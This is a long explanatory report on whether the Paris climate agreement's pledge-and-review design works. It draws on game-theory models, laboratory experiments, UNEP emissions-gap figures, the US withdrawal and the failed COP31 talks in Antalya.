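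Real thresholds are often very uncertain. Barrett cites an estimate, based on evidence about past climates, that the large polar ice sheets have a critical threshold between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide. Some natural systems recover more slowly from disturbances as they approach a tipping point, which could give warning. But this slowdown can fail to appear before a real threshold or appear when there is none, and it may come when avoiding the catastrophe has already become very expensive.

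The economist Martin Weitzman argued that if possible losses have no upper limit, the expected benefit of cutting emissions can be infinite. Each state would then do everything it could, whatever the others did, and no treaty would be needed. Barrett objects that this depends on a strong assumption about how bad people consider extreme losses to be. The same assumption would imply that individuals place an infinite value on avoiding any risk of death, and people do not behave that way.

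### How much do the assumptions matter?

The stable coalition size of three depends heavily on what a state expects to happen after it leaves. In the basic model, it assumes the others will stay together. Harstad describes a version in which states look further ahead and cannot rejoin once they have left. A coalition of four is unstable, so a state considering leaving a coalition of five knows that another will follow, leaving only three. It would get 15.5 by leaving and 17.5 by staying, so it stays. By the same reasoning, a coalition of eight is also stable. It would bring the ten states' total abatement to 66, compared with 16 in the basic model.

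The basic model allows only one coalition, but states could also form several small ones. Three groups of three, with one state outside, would abate 28 in total.

Real states are not identical, which usually makes large coalitions harder to form because some states gain less than others from the same agreement. An agreement can require smaller cuts from reluctant states or pay them to join. Harstad reports research in which a large coalition needs such payments when states are very unequal, and other research in which the payments raise emissions.

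The models treat each government as a single decision-maker that weighs national costs and benefits. Leaving out domestic politics could bias the results in either direction. Keohane and Oppenheimer expect the Paris Agreement to work mainly through domestic groups that hold governments to their pledges, but a coal industry can also lobby for a weak pledge.

A pledge in these models is also a number that everyone understands, but in practice a government can leave its meaning unclear. In *Commitment ambiguity and ambition in climate pledges*, Tørstad and Wiborg distinguish vagueness caused by real uncertainty from vagueness that governments choose for strategic reasons. Either kind makes it harder for other states to check what a government has done.

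The models also mostly leave out learning. In some of Harstad's models, states receive news about climate damage over time, which gives them a reason to revise their targets. But states in the models do not discover cheaper policies by trying them and comparing results. Sabel and Victor claim this is the main benefit of voluntary pledges, and the models can't be used to test that claim.

Technology may matter more than the choice of treaty. If technology halves the cost of abatement in the ten-state example, each state abates 2 units without any agreement. The total is then 20, more than the 16 achieved with a three-member coalition at the old cost. A coalition of three would raise the total to 32.

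Treaties in turn affect how quickly technology improves. Because of the hold-up problem, frequent new talks can discourage investment, while long commitments fix targets before anyone knows what will be needed. Harstad suggests strict targets that stay in force unless the parties agree to change them. A country that has invested in clean energy can tolerate those targets, so it enters the next talks in a strong position. The Paris Agreement has no such fallback, so no stricter target takes effect when a government submits a weak pledge.

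## What happens when pledge-and-review is tested in experiments?

Economists can test the rules of an agreement by paying people, usually students, to play a game in which they decide how much to give up for their group. Some groups might play with a review stage and others without one. Researchers can't make this comparison with a real treaty like the Paris Agreement, because they can't observe what emissions would have been without it.

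### Does review raise contributions?

Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, modelled a game on the main steps of the Paris process. They put 195 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of five. Each player received 5 black chips worth €0.10 each and 15 red chips worth €1 each, and could keep or contribute them. Every contributed chip of either colour paid €0.05 to each of the five players. The black chips stood for cheap emission cuts and the red chips for expensive ones, although the instructions never mentioned the climate.

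The game also included a possible catastrophe that would cost each player €20. It was certain if the group contributed 50 chips or fewer. Each chip beyond 50 lowered its probability by two percentage points, down to zero at 100 chips. A group had only 25 black chips, so it could not reduce the risk without giving up red ones. Beyond 50 chips, contributing a red chip cost its owner €1 and brought the owner an expected €0.45, but it brought the whole group an expected €2.25. Each player therefore earned the most in expectation by keeping every chip, even though the group earned the most if everyone contributed everything.

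Each group first chose a target for its total contribution. The players then announced individual pledges and contributed chips in two stages. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding, and everyone could see all the numbers. In three of the four versions, the players also graded one another from 1 ("very good") to 6 ("insufficient"), as German schools do. The grades did not affect anyone's pay and were given after the pledges, between the two contribution stages, or at the end, depending on the version.

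In every version, players pledged less than the target and contributed less than they pledged. A review before or after the contributions raised the proposed targets by about 13 chips, and pledges rose with the targets. Contributions changed much less. They were highest with a review at the end, which raised the average from about 58 chips to 69 and cut the chance of catastrophe from 84% to 62%.

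That would be a valuable improvement, but the evidence for it is weak (P = .112). If review had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in nine. Each version had only nine or ten groups, and their contributions varied widely, from 25 to 95 chips in the version with a review at the end. Barrett and Dannenberg found no sign that review does harm, and they recommend adding other measures to it.

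The timing of a review affected what players rewarded. When players had seen only pledges, they gave better grades to those who pledged more. Halfway through the game, only contributions affected the grades. At the end, among players who had contributed the same amount, those who had pledged more received worse grades. An early review can therefore encourage large pledges that lead to worse grades in a later review.

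Free riders were much of the reason some groups contributed little. In the 11 groups that contributed at least 75 chips, almost nobody contributed five chips or fewer in the first stage. The six groups that contributed 50 or fewer averaged 1.7 players who gave that little, and other members responded by contributing less in the second stage.

A poor grade cost these players nothing, but reputation can have more influence when money depends on it. *Cooperation studies of catastrophe avoidance* (Hurlstone, Wang and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which players alternated between paying into a climate fund and deciding whether to reward one another. A player could spend €1.50 to give another player €3. Players paid much more into the fund in rounds when the others could see their payments, and those who paid more could expect more rewards.

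### Do fines make pledges stronger?

Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim (2025) tested fines as well as pledges and peer evaluation in *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment*. Their 371 participants, recruited at the National University of Singapore, played online in groups of three. In each of 18 rounds, each player chose how much to produce, up to 40 units. Each unit earned 12 points, but a player hit by a disaster earned nothing that round. Each player's probability of a disaster was (Q/100)², where Q was the group's total production in units.

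Self-interested players would each produce 25.8 units, which makes the risk of disaster 60%. The group would do best if each produced 19.2, which lowers the risk to 33% and raises expected earnings from 124 points to 154.

After three rounds without an agreement, each group continued under one of six sets of rules. Where the rules included pledges, each player announced a maximum level of production for the next three rounds, and the group accepted or rejected the pledges as a set by majority vote. Each player could still decline to join after the vote. Where the rules included fines, members paid 8 points for every unit they produced above their pledge. Where they included peer evaluation, players could move reputation points from one group member to another, and the member with the most points at the end had a tree planted in their name.

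| Rules | Players who joined | Pledges below the player's earlier production | Pledges kept | Average production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pledges | – | – | – | 23.5 |
| Evaluation only | – | – | – | 23.2 |
| Pledges | 85% | 33% | 90% | 23.6 |
| Pledges and evaluation | 89% | 16% | 94% | 23.5 |
| Pledges and fines | 80% | 19% | 98% | 24.0 |
| Pledges, fines and evaluation | 67% | 13% | 96% | 23.6 |

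None of the rules reduced production. Participation and compliance were high, but the agreements had almost no depth. The average pledge was between 25 and 26 units, more than players produced without an agreement, so most could comply without producing less. Fines made players more likely to keep their pledges, but a player could avoid them by making an unambitious pledge or not joining.

Peer evaluation did not help either. Players took points from those who produced more, but they did not reward ambitious pledges, and players who lost points did not then produce less. Pledges were less ambitious with evaluation than without it, although that difference could be due to chance after correcting for the number of comparisons.

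### When do pledges work?

A game with different rules gave a more hopeful result. In *Pledge-and-review in the laboratory* (Lippert and Tremewan, 2021), students in Auckland played 20 rounds in pairs, changing partners each round. Each player had 12 units, and every unit contributed paid 0.75 to both players. In the basic game, players contributed without making pledges first. In the other versions, they made pledges, saw each other's and then voted on whether to accept them. If both accepted, the pledges took effect automatically. If either refused, nobody contributed and each player received a fallback payment.

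Pledge-and-review raised payoffs by about 10%. When the fallback was always 12 units, contributions averaged 5.5 units, compared with 2.6 in the basic game. Contributions also held steady over the 20 rounds, whereas they usually decline in such games.

The vote let players punish a low pledge at little loss to themselves. Suppose one player pledges 12 units and the other pledges 6. If both accept, the first gets 13.5 and the second gets 19.5. If the first refuses, both get 12, so the first loses 1.5 and the second loses 7.5. A generous pledge is also safe, because the player can refuse the deal if the partner pledges too little.

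The result supports pledge-and-review but not Harstad's explanation of it, in which states promise more because they are unsure what others will accept. Lippert and Tremewan created this uncertainty by randomly setting each player's fallback at 6 or 18 units and revealing it only after the pledges. In theory, self-interested players should have pledged all 12 units under this uncertainty and no more than 2 when the fallback was fixed. They actually pledged 6.2 units under uncertainty and 7.6 when the fallback was fixed. Some players with a high fallback accepted low pledges even though they would have earned more by refusing, which made refusal less of a threat.

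In *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation* (2021), Schmidt and Ockenfels compared three ways of negotiating in groups of four. The players differed in how much money they had and how much they gained from a common project. Under individual commitments, each player chose only their own contribution. Under a tailored agreement, the players had to agree unanimously on a separate contribution for each player, as countries tried to do at Kyoto. Under a uniform commitment, each player proposed one minimum contribution for everyone taking part, and the lowest proposal applied to all. Some groups had to keep their commitments, while others could break them freely.

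The table shows average commitments and contributions as a percentage of the amount that would have been best for the group.

| Type of commitment | Committed, enforced | Contributed, enforced | Committed, not enforced | Contributed, not enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 40% | 45% | 65% | 34% |
| Tailored | 33% | 48% | 25% | 34% |
| Uniform | 73% | 83% | 78% | 52% |

Without enforcement, players making individual commitments promised 65% and delivered 34%. Enforcement made them promise less but contribute somewhat more. Uniform commitments did better both with and without enforcement. Under uniform commitments, a player who proposed a higher minimum could raise everyone's contribution, and nobody had to pay more than they had proposed.

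Tailored agreements did worse because the players often couldn't agree on one. With enforcement, only 43% of negotiations over tailored agreements succeeded. When Schmidt and Ockenfels gave all four players the same money and the same benefits, tailored agreements did as well as uniform ones. Equal players already have an obvious number to agree on, and a uniform rule provides one when players are unequal.

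Enforcement explains only part of the difference between these experiments. Lippert and Tremewan's players had to keep any pledges that both sides accepted, which helps explain why they did better than players whose pledges were not binding. But enforced individual commitments achieved less than half of what was possible, and fines in Singapore achieved nothing. In both of those games, one player's larger pledge did not oblige anyone else to do more. In the Auckland pairs, one player's pledge took effect only if the other's did, and under a uniform commitment a higher minimum applied to everyone who took part.

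The Paris Agreement does not enforce pledges or make them depend on one another, so its rules are closer to those of the games in which pledges achieved little.

### What if players know where the catastrophe begins?

A known threshold makes cooperation much easier. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested groups of ten, whose members made non-binding pledges and then tried to contribute enough chips to avoid a catastrophe. When the players knew that they needed 150 chips and that failure would cost each of them €15, 80% of groups succeeded. All groups succeeded when the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, but only 10% did when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips.

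Even slight uncertainty about the threshold made groups much less likely to succeed. Hurlstone and colleagues describe a follow-up by Barrett and Dannenberg, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, in which the success rate fell from 80% to 40% when the threshold could lie anywhere between 145 and 155 chips. No group succeeded when the range was 140 to 160, or about 7% either side of the middle. The estimated carbon dioxide threshold for the polar ice sheets has a wider range, 22% either side. Groups still seem to cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when damage only builds up gradually, according to evidence cited in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, a later study of threshold games.

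Pledges can help when players want to reach a known threshold but need to settle who pays. Hurlstone and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment by Tavoni and others in which groups of six had to raise €120 or face a 50% chance of losing their remaining money. When players started with equal funds, pledges raised the share of successful groups from 50% to 70%. When some players were richer, pledges raised that share from 20% to 60%, because rich players could signal early that they would pay more. The increase among equal players is less certain, and Del Ponte and colleagues cite the same experiment as showing that pledges had no effect on those players' average contributions.

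### Does a ratchet work?

In *More frequent commitments promote cooperation, ratcheting does not*, Gallier, Ockenfels and Sturm (2024) tested a strict version of the Paris ratchet with 368 students in groups of four. In each of five rounds, each player received 100 units and decided how many to contribute. Every unit contributed paid 0.5 to each group member. With the ratchet, players could not contribute less than they had in the previous round.

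| Average contribution per player | First round | Last round | All five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ratchet | 46.4 | 11.1 | 31.5 |
| Ratchet | 20.9 | 35.6 | 28.7 |

The ratchet stopped contributions from falling, but players with it began by contributing less than half as much as those without it. They started cautiously because they could not cut back later if others took advantage of them. Over the five rounds, the two effects roughly cancelled out. By the last round, however, players with the ratchet were contributing three times as much as those without it, so a longer game might have favoured it. The Paris Agreement's ratchet is only an expectation, so a government can weaken a later pledge. This gives it less reason to start low, but also makes the ratchet less effective at holding it to its promises.

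Gallier and colleagues got higher contributions when players made decisions more often. Some groups made five smaller contributions in each round and, after each one, saw what the others had given. They contributed an average of 59.5 units without the ratchet and 58.4 with it, about twice as much as groups that decided once per round. A player could risk a little, wait for others to do the same and then add more. This suggests that shorter intervals between pledges could help, though governments can't revise energy policy as easily as students can change their contributions in an experiment.

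### Does shaming move voters?

A government may care more about its voters than about a poor grade from other governments. In *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance* (2022), Tingley and Tomz asked national samples of Americans to imagine that the United States had joined the Paris Agreement and pledged to cut its emissions by 25%. They randomly varied whether the country kept its pledge, whether foreign countries criticised it and how the government replied. Participants then said whether they approved of the government's conduct.

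Foreign criticism increased public support for keeping the pledge, mainly when the government had made some progress but fallen short. It had little effect when the government had done nothing, perhaps because people already disapproved, or when the government had kept its pledge in full. This second case is a weakness in the Paris design, because a government can protect itself from shaming by making an easy pledge and keeping it.

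Governments could also reduce the effect of criticism by apologising, though this did not remove it entirely. Defiance did little to reduce it. Criticism from allies was no more effective than criticism from other countries. Democrats and independents responded to shaming more than Republicans did, so its effect may depend on whose votes a government needs.

Joining the agreement may itself influence voters. In *International Commitments and Domestic Opinion*, Tingley and Tomz (2019) found that support for emission controls was much higher among Americans who read that their country had joined. Both papers measured opinions about imagined situations in one country, and neither shows that a government would change its policy as a result.

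### What can students show about governments?

The stakes in these games are tiny. Del Ponte's participants earned an average of about US$8 and took around seven seconds to choose how much to produce. The size of an effect in these games is therefore a poor guide to how far a treaty would cut emissions. Games are more reliable for showing whether changing the rules alters behaviour when the incentives stay the same. They can also reveal loopholes that governments have at least as much reason as players to find, such as avoiding a fine by making an easy pledge.

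Some features of the experiments probably make cooperation look easier than it is. The groups had between two and ten members, and free riding generally gets worse as groups grow. Players also knew exactly what everyone had contributed, whereas governments express their pledges in different terms. Inequality can also make cooperation much harder. Hurlstone and colleagues describe a game in which 88% of groups succeeded when all players had the same money and faced the same risk, but only 13% did when the poor players faced a greater risk than the rich ones.

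Other features of the experiments could make pledge-and-review look weaker than it is. Barrett and Dannenberg's players knew one another only by a letter of the alphabet, and no parliament, court or campaign group could hold them to a pledge. They also had no new technology to discover. The games therefore do not test the arguments of Keohane and Oppenheimer, who expect the Paris Agreement to work through domestic politics, or of Sabel and Victor, who stress learning.

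Hofmann, Kyriacou and Schmidt (2022) tried to make the setting more realistic in *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations*. They held six day-long conferences in Germany and Switzerland, at which 120 students represented nine countries and the European Union. At each conference, the delegations in one committee negotiated a common goal, and then each set its own binding target. The other committee negotiated a single carbon price for every country that supported the deal.

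On average, the individual targets cut emissions by about 5% from 2010 levels over 2030–2050, while the common price cut them by about 20%. The difference was statistically significant only for 2050. More countries supported the common price (93%) than the individual targets (80%), although the researchers had expected the opposite. Delegates for Russia and Saudi Arabia often offered their votes in return for a lower price, because they feared a high one would reduce demand for their countries' fossil fuels.

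Most of the students' individual targets were close to the real countries' pledges, which suggests the students took their roles seriously. But the organisers told the carbon-price committee that countries had already agreed to have a common price and to tax imports from places without one. Real governments would have to negotiate both first.

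## What has the Paris Agreement achieved?

Almost every country joined the Paris Agreement, and only the United States has left. Its second withdrawal took effect in January 2026 and reduced the membership from 195 to 194.

But joining requires little. *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties*, a political science paper, lists only 45 states whose first Paris pledge resembled a Kyoto target. These pledges were unconditional, limited emissions themselves rather than emissions per unit of GDP, and covered at least six of the seven main greenhouse gases. The 45 states produced a little over a third of world emissions in 2016, including 13% from the United States. China's pledge did not qualify, because it covered only carbon dioxide and allowed emissions to grow with the economy. Rich democracies were the most likely to make strict pledges, not the countries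 most exposed to climate damage.

### Did governments follow the procedure?

Most governments submitted the new pledges that the procedure required, but late. Only 13 parties met the February 2025 deadline. Down To Earth's *New climate pledges fail to 'move the needle' on warming* reported that 60 parties, accounting for 63% of world emissions, had submitted or announced a pledge by the end of September. The compliance committee counted 149 in July 2026. By 6 November the number had reached 158, covering about 90% of emissions, according to an article in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo about Climate Action Tracker, an independent project that rates countries' climate policies.

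The delay made the review less useful. Kustova and colleagues note that the European Union, China and India were all late. Other governments therefore had little time before the annual conference to study the largest emitters' plans and respond with stronger pledges.

Parties did better at reporting. In July 2026, the UNFCCC reported that 105 parties had met the mandatory reporting requirements and 14 still owed documents. Most of the remaining parties are presumably least developed countries and small island states, which have no fixed deadline. If so, almost nine in ten of the parties with a fixed deadline had complied about a year and a half after it passed.

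Every party also has a pledge in the public registry, but Kustova and colleagues reported in 2025 that some small states were still relying on pledges from 2016. They also found that the pledges are hard to compare because countries chose different baselines, target years and methods. Agreed guidance covers only emission cuts, so governments describe their plans for finance and adaptation however they like.

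### How far would the pledges cut emissions?

The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes an annual Emissions Gap Report, which compares countries' pledges with the cuts needed to reach the Paris temperature goals. The 2026 edition concludes that the world can no longer avoid exceeding 1.5°C of warming. It therefore uses a path on which warming peaks at about 1.7–1.8°C around mid-century and has about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. The South African newspaper Mail & Guardian and Último Segundo's *Emissões devem cair 18% até 2030 para frear aquecimento, diz ONU* (2026) report the main figures. The emission cuts in the table are relative to 2025.

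| Scenario | Cut by 2030 | Cut by 2035 | Warming in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policies | – | – | 2.8°C |
| Unconditional pledges kept | 5% | 11% | 2.7°C |
| Conditional pledges also kept | 8% | 15% | 2.6°C |
| Net-zero targets also met | – | – | 2.1°C |
| Path with the lowest peak | 18% | 45% | 1.5°C |

To follow the path with the lowest peak, countries would have to cut emissions three to four times as much by 2035 as they have promised. That path also depends on removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, and nobody knows whether that is possible. Climate Action Tracker projects similar warming, 2.7°C with current policies and 2.6°C if governments meet their 2030 and 2035 targets.

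Keeping every pledge would lower projected warming by only 0.1–0.2°C compared with current policies. This figure understates the agreement's effect if governments adopted some of their current policies to meet earlier Paris pledges.

UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) projected warming of 2.3–2.5°C based on pledges, down from 2.6–2.8°C in 2024. But about 0.1°C of that improvement came from changes in method, and UNEP expected the US withdrawal to cancel another 0.1°C. The 2026 figures of 2.6–2.7°C are roughly back to the 2024 level.

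In NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century*, Anne Olhoff, a co-author of the 2026 report, gives two reasons for the worse outlook. One is the US withdrawal. UNEP now uses current US policies instead of the American pledge. Último Segundo reports that US policy reversals added about 0.9 billion tonnes to projected world emissions in 2030 and 1.5 billion tonnes in 2035, which could raise warming by 0.1–0.2°C. The other is that researchers revised their estimates of past emissions upwards. UNEP's 2025 report put emissions in 2024 at 57.7 billion tonnes, while the 2026 figures imply about 58.5 billion.

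Removing the US pledge narrowed the gap between what countries have promised and what their policies will deliver, even though governments overall had done little more to meet their promises. The smaller gap is misleading because a country can narrow it by abandoning its target.

### Are the new pledges stronger than the old ones?

The International Energy Agency (IEA) checked the ratchet by calculating what each round of pledges implied for carbon dioxide emissions from energy.

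| Period or round of pledges | Average yearly change in emissions |
|---|---|
| Actual emissions since 2010 | +1.1% |
| First pledges (2016) | +0.6% |
| Revised pledges around the Glasgow conference (2021) | about −1% |
| New pledges, mostly for 2035 | +0.4%, or −0.3% if conditional pledges are met |

The ratchet appears to have worked once, since the first pledges allowed emissions to grow and the Glasgow pledges implied that they would fall. The newest round implies slower progress than the Glasgow round, although part of the difference comes from leaving out the US pledge. Each government may have set a target for a later year that is lower than its previous one, as the agreement expects, without planning to cut emissions any faster.

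The average also combines very different countries. Pledges from advanced economies imply that their energy emissions will fall by 5.5% a year to 2035. Those from developing economies allow growth of 2.6% a year, slightly less than the 2.7% in their previous pledges. Nigeria made its pledge stricter in form by switching from cuts relative to a forecast of rising emissions to a target of 32.2% below its 2018 level by 2035.

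Some large emitters promised very little. The Nation Thailand's *UN warns world failing to curb global warming* (2025) reports that new pledges from Russia and Turkey appeared weaker than the policies they already had. China promised to cut its emissions by at least 7% by 2035, a target that analysts expected it to reach easily.

### Are governments keeping their promises?

The 2026 UNEP report projects that only six members of the G20, a group of the largest economies, will probably meet their unconditional 2030 targets under current policies. They are China, India, Indonesia, Russia, South Africa and Turkey.

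These six have not necessarily done the most for the climate. India's target limits emissions relative to the size of its economy, so the country can meet it while its total emissions rise, as UNEP expects them to. Countries that promised deeper cuts are more likely to miss their targets. Players in the Singapore experiment likewise kept most of their pledges because they had promised little.

World emissions were 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, about 0.1 billion less than in 2024. The estimate is too uncertain to show whether emissions have stopped rising. Fossil fuel emissions rose, but land-use emissions fell enough to offset this, partly because wildfires released less than in 2024. For 2026, the research initiative Global Carbon Budget has estimated a 0.4% fall in carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels. According to LBC's *World faces 'irrecoverable overshoot' on warming without rapid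 action*, the causes are the growth of solar and wind power and the conflict in Iran, so the fall is not entirely due to climate policy.

Countries have made more progress on renewable energy. Since 2015, the world's renewable electricity capacity has grown three times as fast as UNEP's 2015 scenarios projected, and solar capacity seven times as fast. But the world's use of coal, oil and gas still rises each year, and countries are behind on most of the goals they adopted after the first global stocktake.

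### Would emissions have been higher without the agreement?

The best evidence that the Paris Agreement worked is the fall in projected warming. According to UNEP, when governments adopted the agreement, projected warming by 2100 was just under 4°C under existing policies and 3 to 3.5°C under the first pledges. Both projections have since fallen by roughly a degree or a little less. UNEP says the agreement played a central role and sped up the adoption of renewable energy policies and net-zero targets.

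The timing only partly fits this account. La Opinión's *Cinco años sin avances* reports Climate Action Tracker's finding that Paris commitments lowered projected warming by about a degree in the first five years, but that progress has stalled since around 2020. If the review cycle were raising ambition, progress should have continued as governments went through more reviews.

The projections might also have fallen without a treaty. In 2015, forecasters greatly underestimated how fast renewable energy would grow, so some of the fall corrects that error. The agreement may have been partly responsible for making solar power cheaper, but Milkoreit's account shows that cheaper solar power also helped negotiators reach the agreement. National climate laws and policies were also increasing before the agreement, nearly doubling between 2009 and 2014 by Falkner's count.

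Climate policies do reduce emissions. UNEP's 2026 report draws on more than 220 evaluations, in which electricity-sector policies cut emissions by an average of 9% compared with what would have happened otherwise. Carbon taxes and emissions trading cut them by 5% to 13%. It is unclear how many of these policies governments would have adopted without the Paris Agreement.

Researchers have tried to assess the agreement's effect by comparing trends before and after 2015. One measure is carbon intensity, the carbon dioxide emitted per unit of GDP. *Did the Paris Climate Agreement Work?*, a post about a statistical study with Jitong Jiang and Skylar Shi, reports that it fell by about 3% a year from 2015 to 2024, compared with 1% a year from 1960 to 2015. The first pledges implied a fall of about 4% a year. Total emissions still rose by almost 1% a year because the world economy grew quickly.

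The researchers now project 2.4°C of warming by 2100 if current trends continue, compared with 2.8°C on data from before Paris. They estimate that the chance of warming above 3°C has fallen from 26% to 9%. The Royal Statistical Society's *Did the Paris Agreement work?* gives a smaller improvement, from 2.6°C to 2.4°C. The researchers say their data are consistent with an effect of the treaty but do not prove one.

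The answer depends on the comparison period. *We'll Always Have Paris*, an analysis from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, used data from 2006 to 2023 and found that the world's rate of decarbonisation hardly changed after Paris. Fourteen of the 20 largest emitters sped up, but the six that slowed down, including China, produced slightly more of the world's emissions. A comparison starting in 1960 includes decades when hardly any country had a climate policy, which makes the years after Paris look better.

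The estimated fall in carbon intensity also depends on the measure of economic growth. The post on Jiang and Shi's study puts growth in GDP per person at 4% a year since 2015. Smeeton's *Paris Agreement at ten* puts growth in the whole world economy at just under 28% over the decade, or about 2.5% a year. Combined with a rise of a little over 3% in greenhouse gas emissions, this implies that carbon intensity fell by about 2% a year, not 3%.

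For *The Paris Agreement at ten years*, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, asked policymakers and other climate experts to imagine a world without the agreement. About 70% of government respondents and 52% of the other experts agreed that their country's climate policies in 2024 were stringent. Only 32–41% thought those policies would have been stringent without Paris, and 68–76% believed emissions were lower because of it. These are informed opinions, but many respondents work on climate policy and may overrate its results.

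### A test with a comparison group

*Collective Reciprocity* tries to isolate the treaty's effect with a statistical method called synthetic control. Nearly every state belongs to the Paris Agreement, so the paper compares 40 states that made strict pledges with states that made weaker ones, rather than members with non-members. It combines the second group into an artificial comparison country, weighting each state so that the combined emissions before 2016 followed almost the same path as those of the strict group. If the strict group's emissions then fell below the comparison country's, its pledges might be the reason.

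From 2016 to 2022, after adjusting for wealth and democracy, emissions in the strict group were only slightly lower, by 1.4% of their 1990 level. The margin of error runs from roughly 8% lower to 5% higher, so the true effect could be zero, but it could also be a moderate cut.

The paper's results for Kyoto show why the adjustment matters. Countries with Kyoto targets appeared to have cut their emissions more than their comparison group had, by an amount equal to 25% of the 1990 level. The difference disappeared once the author accounted for those countries being richer and more democratic, so they would probably have cut emissions without the treaty.

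The same method did find an effect for the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which extended the Montreal Protocol to HFCs, coolants that warm the climate. States with strict commitments reduced their HFC emissions by about 12% of the 1990 level. This suggests the method can detect a treaty that works. The author credits Kigali's trade restrictions and financial aid for the effect. But HFCs are a small group of industrial chemicals and may be much easier to replace than fossil fuels.

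The test also can't detect any benefit that both groups share. If the Paris Agreement encouraged investment that made solar panels cheaper everywhere, emissions would fall in countries with weak pledges too, and the difference between the groups would not grow. The kind of learning that Sabel and Victor describe would have the same result. The analysis leaves out China and India, and it ends eight years before most of the first targets fall due. It is therefore good evidence that stricter pledges had not yet produced much larger cuts, but weaker evidence about the agreement as a whole.

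### What happened when the United States left?

Donald Trump has taken the United States out of the Paris Agreement twice. He announced the first withdrawal in June 2017, but the treaty did not allow a party to give notice during its first three years and then required another year's wait. The withdrawal took effect in November 2020, and the country rejoined under Joe Biden in February 2021. The three-year restriction had expired by the time Trump returned to office, so the second withdrawal took only a year. US emissions had fallen 17% from their 2005 level, and the second withdrawal ended a pledge to bring that cut to 61% by 2035.

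The US withdrawal has a large direct effect on the climate for a single country. US emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's, as demand for electricity grew and coal power recovered. The post on Jiang and Shi's study estimates that the withdrawal raises warming in 2100 from 2.1°C to 2.2°C and lowers the chance of staying below 2°C from 34% to 27%, if every other country keeps its promises and continues to improve. This assumes that US emissions follow their recent trend, which may be too optimistic given the administration's support for fossil fuels.

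Withdrawal could do more damage if other governments responded by doing less. In the ten-state example, the remaining members of a coalition abate less whenever one leaves. There is little sign that other governments did this after the first withdrawal. The pledges made around the Glasgow conference were the strongest so far, although the United States had rejoined by then and made a large pledge of its own.

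The evidence from the second withdrawal is less clear. No other party had left by July 2026, and 158 countries had submitted new pledges by November. In the G20, only Argentina, Saudi Arabia and the United States had no new plan with a 2035 target. But the new pledges imply slower cuts than the Glasgow pledges did. Sarah Heck, the lead author of Climate Action Tracker's report, said that Canada and New Zealand, like the United States, were rolling back their climate policies.

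This evidence doesn't show that those governments were reacting to the United States. Kustova and colleagues found that pledges are highly sensitive to domestic politics, citing Australia, Brazil, South Korea and the United States as examples. A change of government could explain a weaker policy just as well as a wish to match American inaction. To separate the two, researchers would need to know what each country would have pledged if the United States had stayed in the agreement.

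### What did the failure of COP31 stop?

The annual climate conferences, known as COPs, still run by consensus. At COP30 in Brazil in 2025, oil-producing states opposed official plans to end fossil fuel use and halt deforestation. The Brazilian presidency then decided to pursue both plans outside the formal talks, according to the World Resources Institute, an environmental research group. Countries did agree to triple the money for adapting to climate change by 2035.

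COP31, held in Antalya, Turkey, ended on 22 November 2026 without adopting its main political texts, known together as the Antalya Pact. The last COP to end this way was Copenhagen in 2009. Hindustan Times' *COP31 ends without a deal* reports that more than 130 countries wanted to repeat an earlier call to move away from fossil fuels. Saudi Arabia and Russia resisted stronger language, and the final draft did not mention fossil fuels. The European Union, the United Kingdom, Panama, the Marshall Islands and several others rejected the draft, while India and China were prepared to accept it.

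Accounts of the final negotiations differ. Sources in the conference presidency told Hürriyet Daily News that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels based on earlier decisions, and that the EU then objected to provisions on trade. The EU said it could not support a text that ignored fossil fuels and weakened earlier commitments. Negotiators also disagreed about money. An early draft set a goal of $120 billion a year for adaptation, but later drafts dropped it. Dinakar (2026), in *EU, Russia and Arab states derail COP31 talks*, reports that the EU, the United Kingdom and Japan resisted new funding commitments.

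Countries that want less action have often used the consensus rule to weaken a text. In Antalya, the EU and its allies wanted more action and used the rule to block a text they considered too weak. The rule therefore doesn't always favour the least ambitious side. But a veto can only stop a decision, and the EU and its allies still didn't get the text they wanted.

Countries at the conference still agreed on 36 agenda items, including rules for a programme on climate finance, guidance for international carbon markets and further work on measuring adaptation. They also extended until 2029 a programme on helping workers and communities through the energy transition. Proposals that appeared only in the pact were lost, including a high-level dialogue on exceeding 1.5°C and a plan for adaptation finance. The promise to triple adaptation finance still stands, but countries have not agreed on the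 starting amount.

The pledge cycle also continues, because each party can submit its pledges and reports without the others' approval. Preparations for the next global stocktake are under way. An agreement that required governments to negotiate each new set of targets would have been much more vulnerable to a failure like the one in Antalya.

The need for consensus still limits what the parties can change. They failed to extend a programme meant to speed up emission cuts, after Saudi Arabia and Russia objected to the draft, according to Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026). A stronger review of pledges would need consensus too, as Sabel and Victor warned.

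## Do penalties and trade measures make treaties work better?

The committee that oversees the Paris Agreement can write to a government that misses a deadline but cannot punish it. Some other treaties let members cut off trade or suspend a state's rights. Since the early 1990s, researchers have disagreed about whether treaties need such penalties.

### Why do states comply?

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argued that states tend to keep their promises even when nobody threatens them. Governments help to write the treaties they join, so the terms partly reflect their interests. Officials then follow the rules routinely, because reconsidering every obligation would take scarce time. When a state does fall short, it is usually because the rules are unclear, it lacks the means to carry them out or circumstances have changed. Chayes and Chayes therefore recommended clearer rules,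 practical help and open reporting. They considered sanctions costly, hard to organise and of doubtful use.

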